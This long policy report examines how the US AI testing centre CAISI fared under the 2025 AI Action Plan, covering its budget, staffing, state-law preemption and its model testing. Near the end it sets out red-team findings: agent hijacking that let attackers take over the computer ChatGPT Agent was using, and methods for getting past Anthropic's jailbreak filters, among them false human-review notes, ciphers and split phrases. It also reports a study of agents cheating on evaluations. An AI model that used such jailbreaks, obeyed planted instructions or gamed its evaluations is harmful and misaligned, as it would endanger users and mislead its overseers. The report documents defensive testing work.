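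The guidelines are partly done and address real weaknesses in a field that Bullock described in 2025 as "still in its infancy". But they fit the recommendation less closely than NIST's matching suggests. The plan recommended help for federal agencies, while NIST's stated goal was guidelines "for frontier developers" and advances in measurement. An agency evaluating a chatbot for veterans' benefits can learn from a general document on sound testing, but must still work out for itself what a good answer looks like.

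It is also unclear whether agencies act on evaluations. The Wilson Center found no public record of how they use CAISI's published findings in purchasing or in protecting critical infrastructure.

Agents need separate guidance because they do more than answer questions. An agent that reads a user's email might follow instructions hidden in a message, which is known as agent hijacking. NIST asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, and received about 400 submissions. It also held a workshop on classifying the ways agents use tools. In March its guidelines on agent security were still "upcoming", so that work had begun but was not finished.

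### Measurement research and the July 2026 platform

CAISI's research on agents responds to the plan's call for a science of measurement. To study hijacking, CAISI built an imitation of an office software suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that measures how much effort an attacker needs to exploit a model, and concluded that standard security tests often overstate how well models resist attackers who adapt. Another CAISI study examined how agents cheat on evaluations to get higher scores, which leads evaluators who miss the cheating to overestimate what the agents can do.

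Not all of this work resulted from the plan. NIST published its first hijacking experiments in January 2025, six months before the plan came out. The recommendation to "support" a science also doesn't specify what would complete it, so an agency can satisfy it with work it was already doing.

NIST made a clearer addition in July 2026, when it unveiled the AI Technology Evaluation platform. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that it offers "exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas". If the data stay private, developers cannot train models on the answers. Because the platform measures how well models perform, it fits the plan's interest in reliability more than its concern about weapons. It is also a continuing service that NIST runs itself, whereas a guideline leaves the testing to others.

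### Meetings, testbeds and the consortium

The twice-yearly meetings have begun only in a loose sense. NIST pointed to a series of public webinars, including one in March 2026 that drew more than 1,700 registrations and one in April that drew more than 1,000. The series meets the recommended frequency, but NIST's Information Technology Laboratory ran it, not CAISI, and the March session was about international AI standards. The plan recommended meetings where agencies and researchers would exchange lessons on building evaluations, and webinars that inform the public about NIST's work are a poor substitute. CAISI does chair a task force of security, energy and health agencies on testing AI for national security risks, but it includes only government bodies, not the research community.

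The testbeds have made more progress. According to the Wilson Center, NSF has funded them for agriculture, transportation, disaster response, wireless networks and other fields. It is too early to tell whether they will help researchers bring safer or more useful systems to market.

The consortium had more than 290 member organizations in March 2026, and CAISI was using its agreements with them to access outside tests and data. NIST still listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among its future work, without saying what would change. There is no traceable record yet of the new measurement techniques that the plan called on members to develop.

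The Wilson Center's audit of all 103 recommendations in the plan found a similar pattern. As of August 27, 2026, it counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public information. Agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document.

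## What was CAISI asked to do, and did it have the means?

The plan relies heavily on CAISI for testing and research, naming it in seventeen recommended actions on subjects from Chinese propaganda to data center security. Two of these are the same sentence on building national security evaluations, so there are sixteen distinct tasks. CAISI leads only four of them alone, but the list was still far too long for a center with about $10 million a year.

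### The seventeen actions

The table sorts the actions in AGORA's copy of the plan by type.

| Type | Task | CAISI's role |
|---|---|---|
| Testing American models | Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Leads |
| Testing foreign models | Check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Leads |
| | Test adversaries' AI for backdoors and other dangers, and compare its abilities with American AI | Leads |
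| Research and measurement | Hold meetings on evaluations at least twice a year | Leads |
| | Publish evaluation guidelines for federal agencies | Shares, as part of NIST |
| | Build and maintain national security evaluations (printed twice) | Shares with security agencies and research institutions |
| | Run a program on interpretability, control and robustness | Shares; DARPA leads |
| | Organize a hackathon | Shares with four agencies and universities |
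| | Recruit leading AI researchers | Shares with other agencies |
| Security of labs and data centers | Help American developers protect their technology | Shares the lead with Defense, Homeland Security and intelligence agencies |
| | Write standards for high-security data centers | Shares the lead with Defense, intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the rest of NIST |
| Incident response | Set up a center for sharing AI threat information | Shares; Homeland Security leads |
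| | Add AI to the standards and tools of incident response teams | Shares, as part of NIST |
| | Advise agencies' security officers under revised incident playbooks | Advises |
| Intelligence | Collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects | Shares with intelligence agencies, Energy and the White House |
| | Write a standard on AI assurance for intelligence agencies | Advises |

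CAISI leads four actions, shares eleven and advises on two, if we count the repeated sentence twice. Among the shared actions, recruiting a few researchers takes much less work than writing standards for buildings that must keep out foreign spies.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick also made CAISI industry's main contact in the government for testing and research on frontier AI, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. In March 2026 NIST gave CAISI five focus areas: spreading AI through the economy, shaping international conditions in favor of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Testing American models for weapons risks fits best under secure deployment, but it is not a focus area of its own.

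### The less obvious tasks

A Chinese model might repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan or refuse to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. To measure this, testers can ask Chinese and American models the same questions in both languages and count how often the answers match official positions. The plan places this task in its section on free speech, separate from the one on weapons. The task could receive a good share of any new money. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* includes a $16 million increase for CAISI, of which $5 million is for research and published evaluations that promote AI that "protects free speech and American values". The other $11 million is for rapid testing of capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats.

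Helping developers protect their models mainly means preventing theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the product of a very expensive training run. The plan names hackers and insiders as threats. CAISI's existing dealings with the companies help, but catching a disloyal employee takes different skills from testing a model's answers about viruses.

The data center standards are for facilities that the military and intelligence agencies would use, which must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". Data centers that secure may not exist yet. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI's finding that neither existing data centers nor AI labs are secure enough to stop such states from stealing a model.

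Incident response covers what agencies and companies do when an AI system fails or someone attacks it. The plan recommends adding AI to responders' standards and to their "fly-away kits", the portable equipment they take to a site. It also recommends that agencies' security officers consult CAISI, among others, where appropriate. Under the information-sharing scheme, a bank that suffered an AI-assisted attack would report it, and the new center would warn other banks and utilities. CAISI has since published key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI models. Advising during emergencies is harder to plan for because it needs experts who can drop their other work.

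### Why the budget figures differ

Congress provided "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to the statement accompanying the spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ. The same statement gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work as a whole, but it sets no minimum for CAISI. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the amount was also $10 million in each of the two previous years, so CAISI took on the plan's tasks without a larger appropriation.

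The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the center to grow, puts the operating budget at $15 million. That figure includes a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The loan predates the plan and had a narrower purpose, mainly building evaluation tools and testing models and safeguards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, gives the lower figure, which matches the appropriation alone.

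The comparisons with Britain vary for similar reasons. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a budget of roughly $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, gives the UK institute almost six times CAISI's funding. If Transformer started from $15 million, that implies almost $90 million, fairly close to the Associated Press figure. The FAS memo's ratio of one-tenth may rest on the £100 million (about $125 million) that it lists as the UK institute's initial funding, which is not an annual budget.

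### How IFP reached $84 million

IFP estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year to do all the tasks that the plan and Lutnick's announcement gave it. It grouped the tasks into four lines of work, estimated how many people each would need, and added support staff and other costs. IFP gives dollar amounts for the four lines of work but percentages for overhead, contracts and computing. In the table, those percentages are converted to dollars using the total, and the remainder is listed as support staff.

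| Part of the budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | about $13 million |
| Overhead, at 10% of staff costs | about $6 million |
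| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs plus overhead | about $7 million |
| Computing, at 8% of staff costs plus overhead | about $6 million |
| Total | $84 million |

The estimate depends mostly on headcount. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200 and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other employment costs, or about $350,000 per person. At that rate, the four lines of work would employ about 150 people. CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43, with nothing left for computing.

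IFP also estimated that a "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. This version could run basic evaluations of American and foreign models, hold the twice-yearly meetings and write baseline standards, but it could not work with DARPA on interpretability, run the hackathon or do much to protect companies' technology. CAISI had a little over half of the $26 million.

The $84 million is a rough figure, and should be treated with some caution because IFP prefers a larger center. IFP noted that its budget is on par with those of similar organizations, but this is weak confirmation because it had already compared its estimates with staffing at the UK institute and others. The figure could also be too low, because IFP assumed that most evaluations can run "for many years" before they need major updates. That looks optimistic given how quickly such tests go out of date. IFP also budgeted few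 staff for research on backdoors, an unsolved problem that could use many more people.

CAISI's $15 million budget did not cover the basic version of all its tasks, which would have cost $26 million. This shortfall matters more than the gap between $15 million and the $84 million needed for more thorough work, because people can disagree about how thoroughly CAISI should do each task.

The White House's budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would roughly pay for the limited version by raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give $28 million, probably because they count a $947,000 inflation adjustment as part of the increase. CAISI's increase is the only program increase in the NIST request. The request would cut NIST's total budget by 28%, not counting projects that individual members of Congress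 had added, and the cuts would extend to the laboratories whose expertise CAISI can draw on.

With the extra money, NIST's performance target was to publish eight rapid testing reports on frontier models in 2027, rising to twelve a year by 2029. Without it, the target was four in 2027 and five by 2029. These targets became much less meaningful when CAISI stopped publishing its reports in the summer of 2026.

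### Staff, computers and clearances

NIST had 93 positions for all its AI work in fiscal year 2026, and CAISI's staff filled only some of them. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, according to Transformer. Transformer also pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on several recent models list vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. This suggests the extra staff matter, though CAISI may have passed on findings that the companies did not publish.

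The 2027 request would add 34 positions. NIST expected to fill them gradually, so it budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year. The positions include five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking, but none has biology or chemistry in its job title. Salaries, excluding administrative support, range from about $144,000 to $169,000, well below the figure IFP used.

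AI companies often pay new PhDs twice the pay cap that applies to most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. Some of these people also own shares in AI companies, which complicates taking a government job testing those companies' products. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and should recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty". CAISI also takes guest researchers and works with nonprofits, which adds expertise without adding permanent staff. It has also lost staff, and it changed directors twice in 2026.

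Computing is a problem mainly when CAISI needs a model's weights. Testers can do a lot by sending questions to a model on its developer's computers. To examine its inner workings, they need to run the model themselves, which makes their own computers a target for thieves. The FAS memo suggests a secure cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The difficulty is security, because the most sensitive work would need a facility that is cut off from outside networks and can withstand attacks by foreign governments. Such a facility takes years to plan and build.

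Much testing uses no classified information, but some tests of weapons knowledge use it, and the people who run those tests need security clearances. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. For classified ones, it depends on cleared staff and secure computers, and the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies have many more of both.

### No law behind the center

Congress did not create CAISI, so in principle a commerce secretary could change its tasks or close it without a new law. This makes it harder to hire people away from secure, well-paid jobs, or to assure companies that the office holding their secrets will still exist in three years.

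The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would give the center a legal basis and place it inside NIST. The center could make voluntary agreements for classified and unclassified evaluations, and its director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The director would also join any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies. The center could hire up to 15 experts outside normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. It would have no regulatory power, and the law would expire after five years.

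The bill would authorize $20 million a year, less than the White House requested for 2027, and Congress would still have to pass a separate spending law to provide the money. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the funding "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the cap of 15 experts. A Senate Commerce Committee bill would also write the center into law. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

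### Proposals for a larger center

The FAS memo proposes expanding CAISI into "CAISI+", with 80 to 150 technical staff and separate divisions for evaluations, emergencies and research. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. CAISI+ would also test models for deception and power-seeking. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of senior security officials. That would be a big change for an office within a measurement agency, and larger agencies might resist it.

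The other FAS proposal, a National AI Laboratory, is meant to avoid the pay problem. It would be a federally funded research and development center, which an outside organization runs for the government, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Its researchers would not be civil servants, so the laboratory could pay them closer to market rates. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, FAS points to a software engineering center with about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. CAISI would coordinate standards and policy inside the government and help oversee the laboratory.

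A new laboratory would take about 18 months to establish, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes. Commerce would also have to show that no existing source meets the need. It would have to show that its own staff know enough to judge the laboratory's work, so a laboratory could add to CAISI's expertise but not replace it.

IFP lists quicker sources of money. Commerce could shift funds from NIST's main research account, which IFP puts at about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. That probably overstates what is available, because Gates and Szakal show only $844 million for NIST's laboratory programs in 2026, excluding projects chosen by members of Congress. Other agencies could pay CAISI to run evaluations for them, but IFP thought such stopgaps would not fund even the limited version.

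Another view is that CAISI can stay small because it has larger partners. The Department of Energy knows about nuclear weapons and has classified computers. Its Oak Ridge computing facility alone costs $200 million to $300 million a year to run, according to the FAS memo. Duplicating any of this would be wasteful. A small center could deal with the companies, bring in specialists for each test and make sure agencies use comparable methods, as it already tries to do through the task force it chairs.

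This is a good argument against building a second Energy Department inside NIST, but a weaker one for a $10 million budget. IFP already assumed in its estimate that other agencies would help develop the chemical, biological and nuclear tests. CAISI cannot order those agencies to lend it people or computers, and they have their own work to do. Coordination was also a problem in 2026. According to IFP, weeks after Anthropic released Mythos to selected organizations, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still did not have access to the model.

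## Why did a deregulatory plan keep a role for government testing?

The AI Action Plan's first recommendations are about removing rules, but it also assigns tasks to CAISI. These are largely compatible because the plan presents testing as a service to national security and to business, and includes nothing that would bind a developer. Deregulation and testing conflict mainly where states have passed binding rules of their own.

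### A race with fewer rules

The White House's introduction to the plan compares AI to the space race and predicts that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On the opening page, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. At the launch, White House AI adviser David Sacks said, "We believe we're in an AI race" (AFP, *Trump admin unveils AI strategy to maintain US dominance*, 2025). On this view, a rule that slows an American company also helps China.

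Several recommendations in Pillar I follow from that. One concerns the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The plan recommends reviewing every FTC investigation begun under Biden to make sure that none relies on a theory of liability that would "unduly burden AI innovation". It also recommends changing or canceling existing orders that impose such a burden. In *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Andrews reports that Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said companies should bear legal responsibility when their design choices make harm more likely. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

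The plan also recommends deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide that helps organizations manage the risks of their AI systems. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that some of these are real risks. The recommendation is awkward for NIST because a measurement agency's results are useful only if people believe that politics did not shape them.

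One of the three executive orders that Trump signed that day, aimed at "woke AI", requires agencies to buy only language models that are neutral and do not slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", according to Computer Weekly's *US seeks 'unquestioned' AI dominance*. Matt Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute liked much of the plan but called this a mistake, partly because foreign customers would not want models shaped by the American government's preferences. Nonnecke noted that developers may have to disclose prompts, specifications and evaluations to show that they comply, so the administration was willing to ask developers for documents when the subject was political bias.

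The plan also supports open-weight models, because startups can adapt them freely, businesses can run them without sending sensitive data to a vendor, and academics need the weights for rigorous experiments. It does not reconcile this policy with the danger that a released model cannot be recalled.

The introduction lists three principles for the whole plan. The last is to prevent the theft and misuse of advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". Testing therefore had a small place in the plan's stated purpose.

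### Who wrote the plan

Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed the plan, but Dean Ball wrote most of it. Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed a strict California AI safety bill in 2024, published a list of proposals for the new administration soon after that year's election. Kratsios later offered him a job at the White House science office, as Ball recounted in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. He stayed four months and left in August 2025.

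In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview, Ball described a drafting process that gave him a lot of control. By late April the text was about three-quarters of the way to its final form. He then sent each agency only the parts that concerned it, to avoid leaks and to keep the whole government from commenting on everything. The Commerce Department saw nearly all of the text because so many actions named the department. Ball also used AI to simulate agencies' objections before hearing the real ones.

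The plan could include only actions that agencies could take under existing law and within existing budgets, which helps explain why the testing is voluntary. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discussed why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority to require government vetting before a model's release. The administration could have brought back Biden's narrower requirement to report test results, but it had just repealed it and called it the start of an "onerous regulatory regime".

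In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, recorded about eleven months after the plan came out, Ball also said that he had written it both for officials as they were in 2025 and for the same officials once they took advanced AI more seriously. He had expected models with "scary" hacking abilities by late 2025 or early 2026, and biology abilities probably soon after. He said the plan contained little about AI governance partly because of a "tough Overton window" inside the administration, meaning that his colleagues would consider only a narrow range of ideas. He also thought that governance was mostly a job for Congress.

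In Ball's account, the testing section was a foundation that officials could build on later. This fits the plan's text, which gives CAISI a broad job and few details. But Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, gave this account after the hacking forecast had come true, so hindsight may have made the design seem more deliberate than it was.

### Separating tests from "safety"

Kratsios and Ball objected less to testing than to the politics they associated with it. A week after the launch, at the Washington think tank CSIS's event *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios said that fear had driven nearly all of Biden's AI policy. He called the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations "pulled out of thin air" and said that more than 33 models had already passed it. But he also said that the government had "a very important responsibility" to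 evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He thought those risks should be one item in a plan with 90 others and must not become "the dominant driving force" of AI policy.

Kratsios claimed that nobody could define "safety" when the Biden administration set up its institute, and that some people took it to mean weapons while others took it to mean DEI. Ball made a harsher version of this argument on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2025), with Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein. He had the impression that people worried about catastrophic risks had often been "useful idiots" for others who wanted to put a political agenda into AI systems.

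This description of Biden's policy is only partly fair, because none of the tests that developers had to report under the 2023 order was about diversity. The belief still mattered because it gave the new administration a way to keep the tests it wanted. Officials could drop the word "safety" from the institute's name, delete references to DEI and misinformation from NIST's framework, and present what remained as security and measurement.

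Ball even saw the worry about "woke AI" as a reason to study models. He imagined a future model that someone had programmed to undermine the president in ways too subtle for anyone to notice. The government would have a clear interest in detecting such behavior, at least in models it buys. A conservative who cares little about bioterrorism might support interpretability research for this reason.

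Evaluations also had some Republican backing before Trump returned to office. The House Science Committee (2026) noted that in December 2024 a bipartisan House task force, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, recommended advancing AI evaluations.

### What testing offered the administration

The best-documented motive, given in the testing section itself, is that the risks in American frontier models are likely a preview of those that foreign adversaries' models will soon pose. This also fits the plan's aim of winning the AI race, because a government that wants to stay ahead needs to know what its own companies' models and its rivals' models can do.

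Trust is another reason, which the plan gives in several places. In AGORA's copy, the section on adoption says the main obstacle to using AI is slow uptake by large organizations, not a shortage of good models. It attributes the slow uptake to "distrust or lack of understanding of the technology", complex regulation and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". The last of these implies that too little guidance can also slow adoption, which is a notable admission in a deregulatory plan. The need for trust is clearest in the armed forces, which the plan wants to adopt AI "aggressively" but which cannot rely on unpredictable systems.

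Kratsios gave the example of a bank that wants to use a language model but needs to know that it will not leak customers' data. A NIST standard for testing this could give the bank the confidence to go ahead. This argument is strong for tests of reliability and security but much weaker for tests of weapons knowledge, because a bank gains almost nothing from learning whether its chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen.

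Companies also wanted technical help. Kratsios described the state of the art in biological testing as a biologist sitting in front of a model and trying to get dangerous output from it. This method is slow and depends on rare experts, some of whom work at the government's national laboratories. Scientists still don't know how to turn such sessions into a repeatable measurement, and NIST specializes in measurement. According to Andrews, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the administration for keeping NIST and CAISI involved in setting standards.

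Anthropic also supported government testing in the White House's public consultation, which drew about 10,000 responses. In March 2025, it asked the government to build the capacity to test both American and foreign models for national security risks, and to preserve the AI Safety Institute and its agreements with companies. The plan does nearly all of this, but Anthropic's request may not have been the reason, because Ball told Statecraft that he had done most of the underlying research before he joined the White House. IST, a security think tank that also responded, was "heartened" to see many of its issues addressed but thought that the plan did not deal adequately with how powerful AI could become.

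In its response, OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government, sharing knowledge and access, in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. A federal testing center would help a company in such a deal, because the company could argue that it already answers to the federal government and should not also have to answer to California and New York. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

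The plan kept the federal contact point from OpenAI's proposed bargain but did not exempt companies from state law, which the White House could not do by itself. The testing section does not mention the states. Kratsios told CSIS that Congress could override state laws and write CAISI into law, but he listed these as separate subjects. There is therefore good evidence that some companies supported CAISI because they wanted to displace state rules, but weaker evidence that the drafters kept it for that reason.

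Continuity of staff is an even weaker explanation. It made testing easier to keep, but it probably did not persuade anyone that testing was worth keeping. CAISI, the renamed institute, inherited agreements, test methods and specialists, and Ball observed that every agency wants to appear in every recommendation. But the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had left in February 2025, and NIST was losing researchers.

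### The clause on state funding

Weeks before the plan appeared, Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The proposal, part of a large budget bill, made federal broadband money conditional on compliance. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

The plan took up the idea in a milder form. Federal money for AI should not go to states whose "burdensome" AI rules would waste it, according to the plan, though states should stay free to pass "prudent laws" that do not hold back innovation too much. The White House budget office is to work with agencies so that they consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's AI rules may make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission is to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its own duties.

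The plan doesn't define "burdensome", so how much this threatens a state depends on how the word is read. If a state hospital system wins a federal grant to test an AI diagnostic tool and a state law forbids doctors to use it, the law clearly wastes the grant. A law that makes OpenAI publish a safety policy has no effect on the hospital, so on a narrow reading the state should keep its money. On a broad reading, any strict AI law could count against every AI grant the state applies for. Nonnecke feared that the clause would penalize states for adopting stronger transparency or safety rules.

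Kratsios and Ball, who helped write the plan, read its provisions on state laws narrowly. Kratsios called the funding and FCC measures "pretty niche" and said the real solution required Congress. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the clause was aimed at the most heavily regulatory state bills, not at laws on matters like deepfakes. Even so, the lawyer Peter Stockburger told Andrews that the plan's approach to the states added to companies' uncertainty.

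Later federal efforts went further. In late 2025 Republican leaders in Congress tried to attach a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which turned the plan's mild language into a campaign against state laws:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.
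- States with laws on that list could lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies could make other grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
- The FCC was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- Sacks and Kratsios were to recommend a law to Congress that would replace state AI rules with a national framework.

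The order exempted some kinds of state law, such as those on child safety, but not laws on frontier models.

### California's and New York's laws

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Kratsios had ridiculed. Its strictest requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The maximum fine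 is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it about a week after Trump's December order, following an agreement to bring it closer to California's law. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed version drops the ban and relies on disclosure. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

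An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the December order left both laws in place, but it made their future less certain. A court could strike them down, the FCC could try to replace them, and Congress could override them. As The Cognitive Revolution noted, Congress had not overridden them in mid-2026, and states were still adding laws like them. Illinois, for example, put similar transparency provisions in its SB 315.

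The administration's campaign against state disclosure laws conflicts most clearly with the plan's testing section, because these laws can give CAISI information that an uncooperative developer would otherwise keep to itself. If the invented company Halden were large enough for California's law to apply, it would have to publish a summary of its biological findings when it released the model, and CAISI could read it. If the campaign succeeded, the administration would lose a source of information about the frontier risks it wants to understand. However, neither state tests models itself or can stop a release just because a model is dangerous, so the laws would supplement CAISI's work without replacing it.

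The usual argument against state rules also applies poorly to these frontier laws, because their main duties fall on very large companies and the laws are converging. Kratsios illustrated the argument with a startup that has to work out how to comply with both California's rules and Colorado's, while a giant company has enough lawyers to manage. His complaint is fair for laws covering everyday uses of AI. Ball, who supported SB 53 after opposing its predecessor, sees the real patchwork problem in other laws, such as Illinois's ban on AI mental health services.

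### Partnership or cover for inaction?

The administration sees light rules and voluntary testing as supporting each other. Kratsios argued that the agencies that already regulate cars, medical devices or banks should regulate AI in those fields, without a general AI law like the European Union's. CAISI would give everyone better ways to measure models, which would help companies sell them and customers trust them. A company may also be more open with testers who cannot punish it. And if light rules keep American developers ahead, testing their models gives more warning of what adversaries will be able to do. But regulating AI field by field leaves nobody responsible for a general-purpose model that helps a terrorist.

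Critics worry that testing without rules lets officials cite CAISI as proof that they take the risks seriously while opposing every law that would make developers address them. Jain made a similar criticism in July 2025, calling the plan "unbalanced" because its support for evaluations and security did not make up for its efforts against state regulation. The public may also assume that the government has approved any model it has tested, although CAISI does not approve models.

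The criticism is strongest when applied to state laws. A federal government that declines to regulate still leaves others free to try. If it also tries to stop the states, it has to offer something in place of their laws, and voluntary tests are a weak substitute. The criticism is less convincing as an explanation of why the drafters included testing. Tests produce evidence that can make inaction harder to defend, and officials turned to testing again in 2026 with Executive Order 14409.

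Ball thought companies should have to give more in return for protection from state laws. He told Frazier and colleagues that it would be "complete insanity" to grant a company that protection and a shield from liability merely for publishing technical specifications and describing its precautions against biological misuse. A company that only volunteers for CAISI's tests and can ignore the results would have an even weaker claim.

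## What testing followed from the plan?

After July 2025, CAISI tested both American and Chinese models, but it published far more about the Chinese ones. Most public information about the American tests comes from two company blog posts and a press release.

### Flaws in ChatGPT Agent and in Claude's safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described about a year of work with CAISI and UK AISI. One product tested was ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and uses a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI had early access to the product, learned how it was built, and later attacked the released version, finding two new security flaws.

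CAISI's testers first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting these flaws. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

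Anthropic had the two institutes attack its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for many different dangerous requests, so it is much more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses that the testers found:

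- A false note claiming that a human had reviewed the material could get it past the filters entirely.
- Ciphers and swapped characters could disguise a harmful request.
- An attacker could split a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces and spread them through a longer text.
- An automated system could keep refining a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

Anthropic patched the false-note trick and improved its filters against ciphers. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak that encoded whole exchanges to avoid detection, because a narrow patch would have left the system open to similar attacks.

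It is hard to tell how much of this was CAISI's work. Anthropic did not say which institute found which weakness. OpenAI did, and the biological findings it reported came from UK AISI, which sent it more than a dozen reports of flaws in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

The plan also deserves less credit than the government gave it, because it endorsed work that had started under the 2024 agreements. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) presents the work as something Trump assigned through the plan. But OpenAI dates the ChatGPT Agent project to July 2025, the month the plan came out, and NIST acknowledged that CAISI had been helping developers for a year.

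### How a test of an unreleased model runs

The companies' accounts and NIST's later announcements describe roughly this sequence, though not every test includes every step:

1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model or a prototype of its safeguards before release. CAISI may get only a cloud connection, as it did when it compared American models with a Chinese one in 2026. Anthropic also handed over descriptions of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on prohibited requests.
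2. Testers measure what the model can do with its safeguards reduced or removed. Some safeguards are separate filters, which the developer can switch off. Others are refusals trained into the model, and removing those takes a specially made version. Without one, the model may still refuse some tasks, which lowers its score.
3. Government specialists join in where the subject requires it, in a classified setting if necessary.
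4. Testers add the safeguards back and look for ways around them. Anthropic let them see the scores that its filters gave each message, so they could tell whether a change of wording had brought an attack closer to success.
5. CAISI reports what it found, the developer makes changes if it chooses to, and the testers try again. Anthropic was in contact with them daily during critical phases.
6. Testing can continue after release, when the model is part of a finished product. The ChatGPT Agent flaws came to light at this stage.

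This access makes the testers stronger than most real attackers. For instance, while UK AISI was testing, OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A successful attack under these conditions shows that a weakness exists, but an ordinary criminal might never find it or might be banned first.

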